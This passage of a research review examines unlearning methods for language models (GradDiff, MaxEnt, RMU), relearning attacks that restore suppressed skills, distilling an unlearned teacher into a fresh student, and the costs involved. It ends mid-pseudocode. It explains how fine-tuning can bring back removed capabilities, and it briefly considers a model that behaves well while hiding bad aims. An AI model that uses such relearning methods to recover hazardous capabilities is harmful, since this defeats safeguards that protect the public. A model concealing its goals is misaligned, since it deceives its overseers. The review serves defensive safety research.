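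GradDiff at a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$ looks as good as MaxEnt but seems much more fragile. A slightly lower rate left multiplication almost untouched, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ destroyed addition, and at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ much of both abilities returned. With only ten training steps, small changes in the early steps could well cause these jumps. MaxEnt's results changed more smoothly with the learning rate, so a developer can have more confidence in a setting that tested well.

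For RMU, Lee and colleagues chose a learning rate of $8 \times 10^{-6}$, which gave 61.5% on the retained operations and 6.75% on the forgotten ones. No learning rate in the sweep gave a good result. For each one, some setting of GradDiff or MaxEnt preserved more performance on the retained operations and suppressed the forgotten ones at least as well. The student distilled from the RMU teacher was also less resistant to relearning than the students of the GradDiff and MaxEnt teachers.

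Arithmetic was probably harder for all three methods because its wanted and unwanted skills overlap much more than English and Korean do. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) links this kind of side effect to how much a model uses the same internal representations for both capabilities. To avoid judging a method by one badly chosen setting, the paper runs each method at several settings and compares trade-offs using the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other setting beats on both measures at once.

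These results don't show that RMU is a bad method in general. Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods on WMDP, the benchmark RMU was designed for, and judged that RMU had the best balance between forgetting and retained usefulness. RMU also has more settings to get wrong than MaxEnt, including the layer, the length of the target and the weight of the retain term. The ranking seems to depend on the task, so developers should run a sweep on the capability they want to remove instead of relying on someone else's.

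### Labels and repetition

Lee and colleagues give 0.01% of the pretraining corpus as the upper limit on labelled data, but the published settings for their language experiments allow for somewhat more. MaxEnt and GradDiff ran for 100 steps with 4 Korean passages per step, or 400 in total. At the maximum length of 2,048 tokens each, these passages would contain about 0.8 million tokens, or 0.04% of the corpus. Even at that length, one person could check them in a few days.

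Such a small sample works only if it represents the whole capability. A few hundred pages of almost any Korean text will do, because Korean texts share a script, a grammar and most of their common words. A hazardous capability may be less uniform, so a forget set that covers one family of viruses might leave the model's knowledge of another intact.

Suppression also takes little enough compute to repeat until the teacher is right. Even if each step used as much English as Korean, all eight MaxEnt runs together would process at most about 13 million tokens, less than 1% of the reference model's pretraining tokens. If a test reveals a fault in the teacher, the developer can change the forget set or the learning rate and try again before distilling. With data filtering, a mistake in the filter may show up only after the new model has finished training.

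### Recognising a bad teacher

Loss of retained ability, as with RMU in arithmetic, is the easiest fault to spot, but a convenient score can miss it. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to unlearn, using gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, then asked it where to find the Eiffel Tower. It correctly answered Paris, then kept repeating the word "work". ROUGE, a common measure of how many words of the reference answer appear in the output, gave this response a perfect score. Yuan and colleagues therefore added a measure of how varied the output tokens are, which falls when a model repeats itself. A student would copy this sort of damage too, so it matters even when the benchmark scores are good.

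A teacher may also still show some of the forgotten capability. To judge this, its score should be compared with that of blind guessing, which is not always zero. In the arithmetic setting, quotients run from 1 to 20, so a model that always gave the same quotient would get about 5% of divisions right if the problems are evenly spread. Always answering 60, the most common product, would get 8 of the 400 possible multiplications right, or 2%. With equal numbers of divisions and multiplications, blind guessing could therefore reach 3.5%. RMU's 6.75% is about twice that, while MaxEnt's 1.25% is below it.

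However, accuracy measures only the model's final answers. A teacher that gives 36 a probability of 0.4 and 42 a probability of 0.3 scores zero on "6 × 7 =", but a student trained on those probabilities still learns that 42 is a strong candidate. It is better to check the probability the teacher gives to the correct answer.

The most misleading fault in a teacher is to succeed on the training objective but fail the actual test. Lee and colleagues had this problem on WMDP, especially in biology and with methods other than RMU. When they trained on the benchmark's original forget and retain texts together with public datasets such as Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the training loss fell as intended, but the effect did not carry over to the WMDP questions. They suspect that the texts differed in too many irrelevant ways. If the forget set consists of research papers and the retain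 set of encyclopaedia articles, a model can satisfy both losses by producing noise whenever the text reads like a research paper, and still answer a plainly worded question about a virus from those papers as well as before. To address this, they rewrote the material as questions and answers, so that the two sets differed mainly in subject.

Before distilling a teacher, a developer could check the following:

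1. Performance on held-out retain data is close to the reference model's, and a person who reads some of its longer answers finds them normal.
2. On held-out forget data, the correct answer is no more probable than under a blind guess. For a MaxEnt teacher, the forget loss should be close to $\ln|V|$.
3. The suppression still holds when the forget test differs from the forget set in format and style.
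4. Neighbouring learning rates give similar results.

If no setting passes every check, the choice depends on which fault is easier to repair later. On WMDP, Lee and colleagues shortlisted three settings for each method and used the one with the best retain performance as the teacher. Prioritizing retain performance is defensible when the distillation budget is small, since the student is unlikely to recover general knowledge that the teacher has lost. But it raises the risk that some of the forbidden capability will pass to the student.

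## Distilling the teacher into a newly initialised student

Many unlearning methods aim to give a model the outputs it would have had if it had never seen the forget data. Lee and colleagues tested whether matching those outputs exactly would be enough, in an experiment they call oracle matching. Nobody knows what those outputs are for a large commercial model, but in the language and arithmetic settings the oracle produces them, so they used it as the teacher.

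### Two students of the same oracle

Both students had the oracle's architecture. One started from random weights, and the other started from the finished reference model, which had already learned Korean (or multiplication and division). Lee and colleagues trained each student to match the oracle's probabilities on the reference model's pretraining data, including the forget material. In the language setting, this meant one pass through equal parts English and Korean. The oracle had been trained only on English, so much of the second student's training made it worse at predicting Korean.

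The KL divergence from the oracle fell close to zero for both students. Lee and colleagues then ran the 500-step relearning attack on both students and the oracle. The student that started from random weights relearned at nearly the same speed as the oracle, while the one that started from the reference model relearned much faster at every learning rate in the sweep.

The two students had the same teacher, data and loss, so the difference must come from their initial weights. Two models can therefore give almost the same outputs and still relearn at very different speeds.

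A model with only two weights shows how this can happen. Its output is $w_1 w_2 x$, and the capability is returning the input $x$ unchanged. The original model has $w_1 = 0.1$ and $w_2 = 10$. Unlearning sets $w_1$ to 0, so the output becomes 0 for every input. A second model, which never had the capability, has $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 0.1$, so its output is also always 0. Suppose we fine-tune both for one step on the example $x = 1$, with squared-error loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.01.

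| | $w_1$ before | $w_2$ | Gradient on $w_1$ | $w_1$ after | Output for $x = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlearned model | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model that never learned | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The unlearned model returns to its original weights after a single training step. An attacker could restore the capability in the other model by using a learning rate 10,000 times higher, but a rate that high would make a real language model stop working.

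The same thing holds for larger models. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights, $q$ the model's probabilities, and $e$ the vector with a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. A small fine-tuning step on one token, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the logits by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\, J J^{\top} (q - e).$$

Two models with identical outputs have the same $q - e$. But $J$ depends on the weights, so the same step can move their outputs by very different amounts.

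No test of a model's ordinary outputs can therefore establish that a capability is gone from the weights. This is a problem for methods like GradDiff and MaxEnt, because their training targets are worse than the oracle's outputs.

The experiment doesn't prove that fine-tuning can never remove a capability, since longer training or a different loss might remove what was left. Lee and colleagues call training on outputs only "likely insufficient". The match was also slightly imperfect. The near-zero divergence is an average over ordinary English and Korean text, so it could hide differences on unusual inputs where the second student still showed some Korean.

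Part of that student's head start might also be unrelated to Korean. It had been through a whole pretraining run before distillation, and a model with more training might learn any new language faster. Teaching both students some Finnish would have been a good way to check this. The original results are weak evidence against this explanation, because the randomly initialised student processed about twice as many tokens as the oracle but relearned Korean no faster.

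### The procedure

A developer with a real model has no oracle, so Unlearn-and-Distill uses a suppressed model as the teacher instead. It works as follows:

1. Suppress the capability in the reference model with GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU. The result is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from here on.
2. Create a student with the same architecture and random weights.
3. Run both models over the reference model's pretraining text, with the unwanted material still in it.
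4. At each position, compute the forward KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's, and adjust the student's weights to reduce it.
5. Stop after as many steps as the original pretraining took.

The student is trained on a lot of Korean text in step 3, but a MaxEnt teacher's output probabilities on that text are nearly uniform, so the student learns to predict Korean no better than chance.

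Distillation often involves a temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax:

$$q_v = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}.$$

Lee and colleagues kept the temperature at 1, which leaves the teacher's probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 2 would turn probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 into about 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, so the student would learn more about the unlikely options. It might also give more weight to faint traces of the suppressed capability, so a temperature of 1 seems sensible here.

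In the arithmetic setting, distillation took 1,000 steps, each using 360 passages of up to 256 tokens, for a total of at most 92 million tokens. The learning rate rose to $7 \times 10^{-4}$ over the first 50 steps and then fell gradually to a tenth of that. In the language setting, distillation took one pass through the English and Korean text, with a peak learning rate of $9 \times 10^{-4}$.

According to the paper, the arithmetic experiment used the same data for distillation as for pretraining, with one part arithmetic to three parts English. But the list of distillation settings gives 75% arithmetic. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the data mixture in the published code.

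### Results for the three teachers

For all six teachers (three unlearning methods in two settings), the distilled student relearned the capability more slowly than its teacher did. This was true whether relearning was measured by the strongest attack at each point or by the average over learning rates. In some cases the student's relearning curve came close to the oracle's.

In the arithmetic setting, the attack brought even the oracle to about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division, as one of the authors mentions in a comment under Lee and colleagues' post about the paper. A student as resistant as the oracle would therefore still solve about half the problems after the attack.

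Distillation worked least well with RMU in the arithmetic setting, where the student did much better than the suppressed model but worse than the students of the other two teachers. Lee and colleagues suggest this happened because the RMU teacher balanced retained and forgotten skills poorly.

The weak result seems more likely to come from the multiplication left in the teacher than from the addition it had lost. A student that is bad at addition should, if anything, find multiplication harder to learn. The teacher's 6.75% accuracy on the forgotten operations may also understate how much multiplication the student could learn from it, since the correct product could often have been the teacher's second or third most probable answer. Lee and colleagues don't report the probabilities needed to check this, and one weak result out of six is too little evidence to settle it.

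### Why new weights matter

Bruce W. Lee, the paper's first author, gave his own explanation a few months later in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). He thinks much unlearning research wrongly assumes that capabilities are separate enough for one to be removed with far less compute than retraining takes. In his view, training finds weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights end up supporting many behaviours. What people call "Korean" or "multiplication" is a consequence of that shared structure and has no module of its own.

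Lee loosely compares the weights to sufficient statistics. A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to a given question. For example, the number of tosses and the number of heads are enough to estimate a coin's bias. But someone who recorded only the week's totals can't subtract Tuesday's tosses from them. In Lee's view, the contribution of the Korean documents similarly can't be subtracted from a trained model's weights.

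This explains why relearning attacks are so effective. Ordinary unlearning changes the weights very little, so the structure behind the capability survives. Further training can then lower the loss most easily by reconnecting that structure to the output, which takes far less work than rebuilding it. In the two-weight model, $w_2 = 10$ is the surviving structure and $w_1$ is the connection.

A student with random weights starts with no capabilities to reconnect. It builds its structure from the teacher's probabilities, and if these contain no Korean, nothing in training pushes it to build the part that Korean needs. Lee also cites work on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up hidden traits from a teacher only if both started from the same weights.

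He also offers a more speculative explanation. Neural networks are good at interpolating between examples they have seen. If a teacher shows only safe behaviour, a new student learns only from those examples, and the hidden capability may lie outside their range, where the student would have to extrapolate. This explanation fits Korean better than arithmetic, because small multiplications are close to repeated addition, and the oracle's 50% after the attack suggests that a model can learn a good part of multiplication quickly.

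According to the essay, damaging the old weights makes removal possible but doesn't guarantee it. Random initialisation is the most complete form of damage, yet the student distilled from the RMU teacher still relearned the capability faster than it should have, so the teacher's outputs must also be free of traces of that capability.

More broadly, Lee suspects that no method will achieve robust unlearning with little compute, and even that the goal may be incoherent given how neural networks learn. The oracle matching experiment supports some pessimism about fine-tuning on outputs, but it used one loss on two small models and didn't test methods that choose which parts of the weights to change. The combined method that Xiao and colleagues tested in 2026 was fairly robust on factual questions, at least against their own attacks. Lee admits in a footnote that he has no formal argument for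 the assumption that reconnecting old structure must be the easiest path.

He also hopes that distillation could help with a model that behaves well but hides bad aims, since a new student would learn what the teacher is pretending to be. The experiments on Korean and multiplication are not much evidence for this. In the discussion under the paper's post, one author was less sure that distillation would reliably affect a property such as a hidden goal, and worried that misalignment might appear in later training anyway.

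### Does the teacher act as a hidden filter?

Roger, who had worked on the tests with held-out facts, questioned in the same discussion whether unlearning was doing anything that a filter couldn't. As he understands RMU, the unlearned model roughly follows a rule: if the text looks harmful, produce noise, and otherwise behave normally. Distilling such a model would amount to filtering the data with whatever classifier is implicit in the rule. He proposed doing this openly:

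1. Label a small set of texts as harmful or harmless.
2. Train a classifier on them.
3. Distil the original model on the pretraining text, and skip the tokens that the classifier flags (or give the student noise as its target there).

The equivalence is easy to see in symbols. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the original model's probabilities, $p_{\text{unl}}$ the unlearned model's and $q$ the student's. Roger's scheme, in the version that skips flagged tokens, minimises

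$$\sum_{x \text{ harmless}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(x) \,\|\, q(x)\big),$$

and Unlearn-and-Distill minimises

$$\sum_{x \text{ harmless}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{unl}}(x) \,\|\, q(x)\big) + \sum_{x \text{ harmful}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{unl}}(x) \,\|\, q(x)\big).$$

If $p_{\text{unl}}$ equals $p_{\text{ref}}$ on harmless text, the first sum is the same in both, so they differ only in the second sum, which teaches the student to produce noise on harmful text. Roger thought this might be useful by itself, and suggested applying losses like GradDiff's or MaxEnt's to harmful tokens during pretraining.

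Addie Foote, another main contributor to the paper, replied that an unsuppressed teacher can leak unwanted knowledge through the probabilities it gives on harmless text. Suppose a company has one data centre in a secret location, Y, and another in a publicly known one, Z. A perfect filter removes every sentence that mentions Y but keeps "The company's data centre is in Z." The unsuppressed teacher has learned both locations, so it gives both Y and Z a high probability after "The company's data centre is in", and the student learns both.

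Suppose, for illustration, that the teacher gives Z a probability of 0.5 and Y a probability of 0.4. The derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the student's logit for Y is $q_Y - 0.4$, so training raises that logit until the student also gives Y a probability of 0.4. In ordinary pretraining on the same sentence, the target is the actual next word, Z, so the derivative is $q_Y$ and training lowers Y's logit. This is why filtering before pretraining can be safe when filtering before distillation is not. The usual evidence for filtering, such as Rathi and Radford's finding that token-level filtering becomes more effective in larger models, comes from pretraining and doesn't show that filtering prevents the leak in distillation.

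Roger accepted the point about the original model but doubted that the unlearned one was any better. If RMU barely changes the model's behaviour on sentences where it doesn't produce noise, the unlearned model should leak on those sentences too. He was only about 60% sure of this and asked whether anyone had tested it. Foote said they had not. She guessed that the noise rule is roughly accurate, but that small differences in the logits on harmless text matter a lot.

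The data-centre example supports Foote more than this exchange suggests. The secret sentence and the public one start with the same words, and a language model must predict the location before seeing it. At that point there is no harmful text to detect, so a rule about harmful text can't describe what an unlearned model does. If the secret sentence is in the forget set and the public one is in the retain set, GradDiff would lower the probability of Y after those words and raise that of Z. MaxEnt would also lower the probability of Y, because a uniform distribution gives it almost none. RMU would push the same activations towards noise for the secret sentence and towards their original values for the public one, and those original values still favour Y. Roger's suspicion therefore seems strongest for RMU, the method he had in mind.

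All this assumes that the labelled examples include the sentences where the original model leaks Y. If they don't, the unlearned teacher might well leak as much as the original. A developer could also delete Y from the original model's probabilities before distilling, but would first have to find every leak, and Foote pointed out that checking only the top prediction won't find them all.

Another author argued that Unlearn-and-Distill has a practical advantage because it needs far fewer labels than filtering. Roger replied that his classifier could learn from the same small set of labelled examples and then label the rest automatically. He seems right, because Unlearn-and-Distill saves labels compared with labelling the entire corpus by hand, which his scheme also avoids.

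The same author also valued being able to correct the teacher before distilling it, because harmless documents can together produce a harmful capability. Roger replied that the student may copy behaviour other than what the developer checks. The developer would also have to check the teacher's predictions on the relevant pretraining text, which takes about as much work as checking a classifier. This is a good reason to include ordinary documents in any test of a teacher, but not a reason to prefer the classifier.

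### Leakage in children's stories

Lee and colleagues had some informal results relevant to the dispute. Two came from TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories for small children, and the team gave no figures for either.

| Setting | Teacher | Forget data removed from the distillation text? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English and Korean | Original model | Yes | Effective |
| TinyStories | Original model | Yes | Student did well on the forget data |
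| English and Korean | Unlearned model | No | Student relearned slowly |
| TinyStories | Unlearned model | Not stated | Student was vulnerable to relearning |

In the first TinyStories experiment, Lee and colleagues filtered the forget data out of the distillation text and used an ordinary teacher. The student still performed well on the forget data, without any attack. They think the wanted and unwanted stories were so alike that the student could learn both from the teacher's predictions on the wanted ones.

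For example, if the unwanted subject were trees, a story about a bird that sits on a fence would pass the filter because it contains no trees. But after "The bird sat on the", a teacher that knows about trees gives some probability to "tree" or "branch", and the student is trained on thousands of such predictions. A Korean word is rarely a plausible next token in an English sentence, so the teacher's predictions on English text contain almost no information about Korean. That would explain why the same filtering worked in the language setting.

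In the second experiment, described in a footnote to their post, Lee and colleagues unlearned a small teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled the teacher into a small student. The student was vulnerable to relearning attacks, even though its weights were new and its teacher had been through unlearning. They say this would not have happened with data filtering. Perhaps the suppression was too weak, or perhaps the teacher stopped writing about trees but its output probabilities on other text still carried information about them.

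These results are not enough to choose between Roger and Foote. Both approaches worked on Korean, and both seem to have failed on TinyStories, although one experiment measured performance before an attack and the other measured relearning. The missing experiment would use the same labels to train a classifier and to make an unlearned teacher, distil a student each way, and attack both students. It would be most informative in a setting with moderate overlap, such as arithmetic.

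The failures suggest that Korean is an unusually favourable case, and that dangerous virology is probably more like the stories about trees. Before distilling, a developer can check for this kind of leak by measuring how much probability the teacher still gives, in harmless passages close to the forbidden subject, to the words it should no longer predict.

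## What full distillation costs

Lee and colleagues trained each distilled student for as many steps as the original model. This is affordable for a model with 100 million weights, but for a large commercial model it would mean paying for pretraining a second time, which could easily stop a developer from using the method.

### Operations per token

Researchers usually compare training compute by counting arithmetic operations. When a model with $N$ weights reads a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes about $2N$ operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss depends on each weight and takes about twice as many operations. Ordinary training therefore takes about $6N$ operations per token.

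In distillation, the teacher has to read the text too, but its weights stay fixed, so it needs only a forward pass. If the student has $N_S$ weights, the teacher has $N_T$ and the text has $D$ tokens, the total cost is about

$$C \approx 6N_S D + 2N_T D.$$

When the two models are the same size, the total compute is $8ND$, a third more than ordinary training on the same text. Distillation therefore takes less compute than pretraining only if it needs fewer than three-quarters as many tokens.

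*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses a more exact formula that accounts for long contexts and large vocabularies, and adds the compute for training the teacher if it doesn't exist yet. In unlearning, the developer has already trained the reference model, and turning it into the teacher by suppressing the capability takes very little compute. For Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, Lee and colleagues used 90 steps with batches of 40 passages of up to 256 tokens, or at most one or two million tokens in total.

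Operation counts predict running time only roughly. For a student with 3 billion weights and a teacher with 8 billion, the formula predicts that ordinary training would process tokens 1.9 times as fast as distillation. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured ratio of 1.77. For a student with 300 million weights and a teacher with 3 billion, the formula predicts 4.3 and the paper reports 2.9.

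To bring the cost down, a developer can store the teacher's outputs, train a smaller student or use fewer tokens.

### Storing the teacher's outputs

A developer who stores the teacher's probabilities on disk can train several students on them. With $k$ students of the teacher's size, training each student takes $(6 + 2/k)N$ operations per token, including its share of the teacher's computation. This is $8N$ for one student and $6.5N$ for four. Storing the probabilities therefore saves no operations when the developer trains only one student and uses each document once.

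Storing the teacher's outputs in advance can make training easier, because the teacher no longer takes up memory while the student trains. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, this reduced memory use from about 103 to 78 gigabytes for a teacher with 8 billion weights and a student with 3.2 billion. Each training step took 18.5 seconds instead of 25.9, not counting the time to produce the stored outputs.

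A complete record is very large because it contains one number for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the text. Busbridge and colleagues estimate that 2 trillion tokens of text would need about 260 petabytes with a vocabulary of 32,000, roughly as much data as the Large Hadron Collider collected in its first ten years. Gemma 2's vocabulary is eight times larger, so the same amount of text would need about 1,000 petabytes even at two bytes per number.

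An obvious solution is to keep only the most probable tokens, as *Let the Data Decide* (2026) does when distilling during continued pretraining. But this distorts what the student learns. If the stored tokens have a total probability of $M$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the student's logit $z_v$ becomes

$$M q_v - p_v,$$

where $p_v$ is zero for every discarded token. The derivative vanishes when $q_v = p_v / M$, so the student learns to be overconfident about the stored tokens and to rule out all the others. Suppose the teacher gives 42, 36 and 48 probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the developer stores only the first two. Training then pushes the student towards 0.84, 0.16 and 0.

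Anshumann and colleagues tested how much this matters by training students with 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens.

| Training method | Tokens stored per position | Student's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | | 2.81 |
| Most probable tokens | 12 | 2.87 |
| Most probable tokens | 50 | 2.80 |
| Most probable tokens | 300 | 2.76 |
| Random sample | 12 | 2.75 |
| Full distillation | all | 2.75 |

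Storing the top 12 tokens was worse than not distilling at all. Storing a random sample of tokens, drawn according to the teacher's probabilities, worked much better. Each sample is a rough approximation of the teacher's distribution, but the samples are right on average, so their errors tend to cancel over many positions. At four bytes per stored token, 12 tokens per position would take about 96 terabytes for 2 trillion tokens of text, about a ten-thousandth of the full record for Gemma 2. Training from the samples was only about 10% slower than ordinary training.

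The evidence on storing only the teacher's top 100 or so tokens is mixed. Busbridge and colleagues found that keeping the top 128 raised the student's loss by 0.11, whereas *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* reports almost the same training loss with the top 100 as with the full distribution. The second result comes from an instruction-tuned teacher and a dataset of instructions and replies. Such a teacher may put nearly all its probability on its top 100 tokens.

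### Stored outputs from an unlearned teacher

None of these experiments used an unlearned teacher. A MaxEnt teacher would be an awkward case because its probabilities on Korean text are almost uniform, so the top 100 tokens hold only about 0.04% of the total. The effect on the student depends on how the developer handles the rest.

If the developer drops the probability outside the 100 stored tokens, $M$ is about 0.0004 and the derivative is tiny, so the student learns almost nothing from the Korean text, much as if a filter had removed it. But if the developer rescales the stored probabilities to add up to 1, as Busbridge and colleagues do, this trains the student at full strength towards 100 tokens that the teacher rated only slightly more likely than the rest. Rescaling would also magnify any knowledge of Korean that remained in the teacher's ranking.

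Some common repairs are sensible with an ordinary teacher but would be much worse with a MaxEnt teacher. Busbridge and colleagues undid nearly all the damage from storing only 128 tokens by giving ordinary next-token prediction 30% of the weight in the loss. Anshumann and colleagues tried assigning the missing probability to the token that actually came next in the text. With a MaxEnt teacher, both repairs would teach the student Korean. The second would give the stronger signal, because it would put at least 99.96% of the target on the real Korean token.

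Random sampling doesn't need that repair, so it looks like the safest way to store an unlearned teacher's outputs. It should still be tested with a relearning attack before anyone relies on it.

### Smaller students

Training a student with a quarter of the teacher's weights takes $1.5N + 2N = 3.5N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of weights in the teacher. This is less than half of what a full-sized student takes. The teacher now accounts for more than half of the total, so storing its outputs for reuse saves a larger share of the compute if the developer wants several students.

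However, the result is a smaller model, so the fair comparison is with pretraining a model of that size on filtered data, which takes only $1.5N$ of compute per token. Distillation with a live teacher takes more than twice as much. It is worthwhile only if the student learns much faster from the teacher than from the text, or if filtering is impractical.

Busbridge and colleagues studied when distillation works better than ordinary training. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss. Distillation produced better students up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the size of the student. Beyond that point, ordinary training caught up. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training is the better choice.

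These results are fairly encouraging for unlearning, where the teacher already exists. But they measure how well students predict English text in general, so they don't show how much compute a student needs to recover everything a particular teacher can do. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student, because a small student may not be able to imitate it well. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap.

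### How many tokens the student needs

The number of tokens needed is the most uncertain part of how much compute full distillation takes. Lee and colleagues fixed the length of their full distillation runs in advance and didn't look for the shortest run that would work. In the comments on their post about the paper, one reader was surprised that distillation should take about as much compute as pretraining and expected closer to 10%. A co-author was also surprised and offered two possible explanations.

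The first was that a distillation temperature other than 1 might let the student learn faster. Busbridge and colleagues provide good evidence against this. They tried temperatures from 0.5 to 10 with students of four sizes, and 1 gave the lowest loss for every size.

The second was that the reference models were undertrained, which would make pretraining look unusually short. This is much more plausible, at least for arithmetic. The arithmetic model trained on a third of a token per weight. The language model trained on 20, which matches a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute. Gemma-2-2B trained on about 1,000. A model improves slowly near the end of such a long run, so a student might come close to the teacher with a much smaller share of the tokens. But a model in ordinary training would also come close to its final performance well before the end,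 so distillation would account for only part of this saving.

In experiments by Anshumann and colleagues, distilling a small student on 10 billion tokens seems to have saved about a third of the tokens that ordinary training would have needed. The distilled student reached a loss of 2.75, compared with 2.81 for ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Ordinary training on 100 billion tokens reached 2.48, and interpolating between the two ordinary runs suggests that it would need about 15 billion to reach 2.75. If the same saving held for a student as large as its teacher, distillation would take only about 10% less compute than pretraining, because the teacher's forward passes also take compute. At 100 billion tokens, the distilled student had no advantage in loss, although it scored slightly better on other tests.

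This makes a tenfold saving look optimistic for a student that starts from random weights and has to match its teacher closely. But the estimate is weak evidence, because the teacher was ten times the size of the student and the experiment wasn't designed to recover the teacher's full performance.

The choice of text also matters. When Anshumann and colleagues distilled a Llama 3 teacher on a dataset unlike its pretraining data, the student's loss was 2.98, compared with 2.99 for ordinary training. When they first fine-tuned the teacher on 50 billion tokens of the new data, the student's loss fell to 2.96. Someone who wants to unlearn an open-weight model but lacks the original corpus might therefore need to fine-tune the teacher too. They would have to do this before suppressing the capability, because fine-tuning on unfiltered text could bring it back.

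Ryan Greenblatt discusses the cost in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025), but he offers judgments rather than measurements. He thinks distilling a pretraining run probably takes less compute than the run itself, but he doesn't know how much less. For example, he is unsure whether distilling GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, could produce an equally good base model with a fifth of the training compute. He expects larger savings when the developer needs only some of the model's capabilities.

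Greenblatt is much more confident about reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. He thinks a developer can transfer the skills learned this way to the original base model for a tiny fraction of what the reinforcement learning cost. One likely reason is that a long attempt at a task may produce only one score, while the student can learn from every token in a transcript of a successful attempt.

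This cheaper kind of distillation would help with unlearning if the unwanted capability came from reinforcement learning, as some hacking skills might. A developer could return to the base model and train it on transcripts that leave those skills out. This wouldn't remove knowledge of virology that the base model had learned from papers during pretraining.

### A worked example

In their experiments on hazardous knowledge, Lee and colleagues distilled Gemma-2-2B on 300 million tokens, which took about 7 hours on one H200, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia. Google had pretrained the model on 2 trillion tokens. At the same speed, distillation on that many tokens would take

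$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000 \text{ million}}{300 \text{ million}} \times 7 \approx 47{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}.$$

Ordinary pretraining doesn't need the teacher's forward passes, so it would take three-quarters as long as distillation, or 35,000 GPU-hours. The table uses these figures to compare views on how much compute distillation needs.

| Assumption | Distillation tokens | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
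| As many tokens as pretraining | 2 trillion | 47,000 |
| A fifth of pretraining compute | 300 billion | 7,000 |
| A tenth of pretraining compute | 150 billion | 3,500 |
| Lee and colleagues' actual run | 300 million | 7 |

The calculation assumes that all 7 hours were spent on distillation, that speed doesn't depend on the run's length, that many GPUs can share the work without losing efficiency, and that the software stays the same. At $8N$ operations per token, the original run performed about 190 trillion operations per second. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* reports 237 trillion with a live teacher on the same type of GPU, so better-tuned code might save about a fifth of the time.

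At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the full run would cost about $140,000. Many companies could afford that, but the cost grows with both the number of weights and the number of training tokens. Distilling a model with 100 times as many weights on 10 times as much text would cost about $140 million at the same price.

### When a developer already distils its models

Busbridge and colleagues list Google's Gemma and Gemini, Nvidia's Minitron and Apple's AFM as model families in which distillation gave better results than ordinary pretraining. Lee and colleagues cite Google's technical reports on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as examples of distillation in practice. A developer who already plans to distill a model only has to suppress the capability in the teacher first, which Lee and colleagues expect to add minimal cost.

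This seems right for the compute, but the existing procedure may need changes. A developer who has already stored the original teacher's outputs has to replace them by running the suppressed teacher over the whole corpus, which takes $2N_T D$ operations. The developer must also check whether the loss includes ordinary next-token prediction, because on unfiltered text that term would teach the student the capability suppressed in the teacher. Developers often combine distillation with next-token prediction, and Anshumann and colleagues cite Apple's models as an example.

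The original model still has the capability, so this arrangement best suits a company that publishes its small student models and keeps the large original on its own servers.

Finally, the student has to start without the capability. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* describes how Minitron's developers make students by cutting parts out of a large model and then using distillation to repair what remains. A student made this way inherits weights from a model that had the unwanted capability, so it might relearn that capability much faster than a student that starts from random weights.

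## Starting the student from a shrunken and noised copy

Full distillation takes so much compute because a student with random weights has to learn English from scratch. An exact copy of the suppressed model would have nothing to learn, but its weights would still contain most of the machinery for Korean. Lee and colleagues tried starting points between these two. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), copies the suppressed model, damages the copy and repairs it by distillation. If the damage ruins enough of the hidden Korean and leaves enough English to build on, the student should need less training than one with random weights and still relearn Korean slowly.

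### The procedure

As in Unlearn-and-Distill, the suppressed model is the teacher. If its weights are $\theta$, the student starts with the weights

$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the student's weights move away from the teacher's. The noise scale $\beta$ sets the size of the noise relative to a standard random initialisation. With $\alpha = 0$, the student is an intact copy. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, nothing of the teacher is left and UNDO becomes Unlearn-and-Distill.

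The noise comes from Xavier initialisation, a common recipe for a new network's random weights. For a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, it draws each number uniformly between

$$-\sqrt{\frac{6}{m+n}} \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{\frac{6}{m+n}},$$

which gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/(m+n)}$. Larger matrices get smaller numbers because each of their outputs is a sum of more terms.

The whole procedure looks like this in pseudocode:

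```
teacher = suppress(reference model, forget set, retain set)
student = copy(teacher)

for each array W of weights in student:
    if W is a matrix:  N = Xavier noise with the shape of W
    if W is a vector:  N = zeros
    W = (1 - alpha) * W + alpha * beta * N

repeat:
    take the next batch of pretraining text
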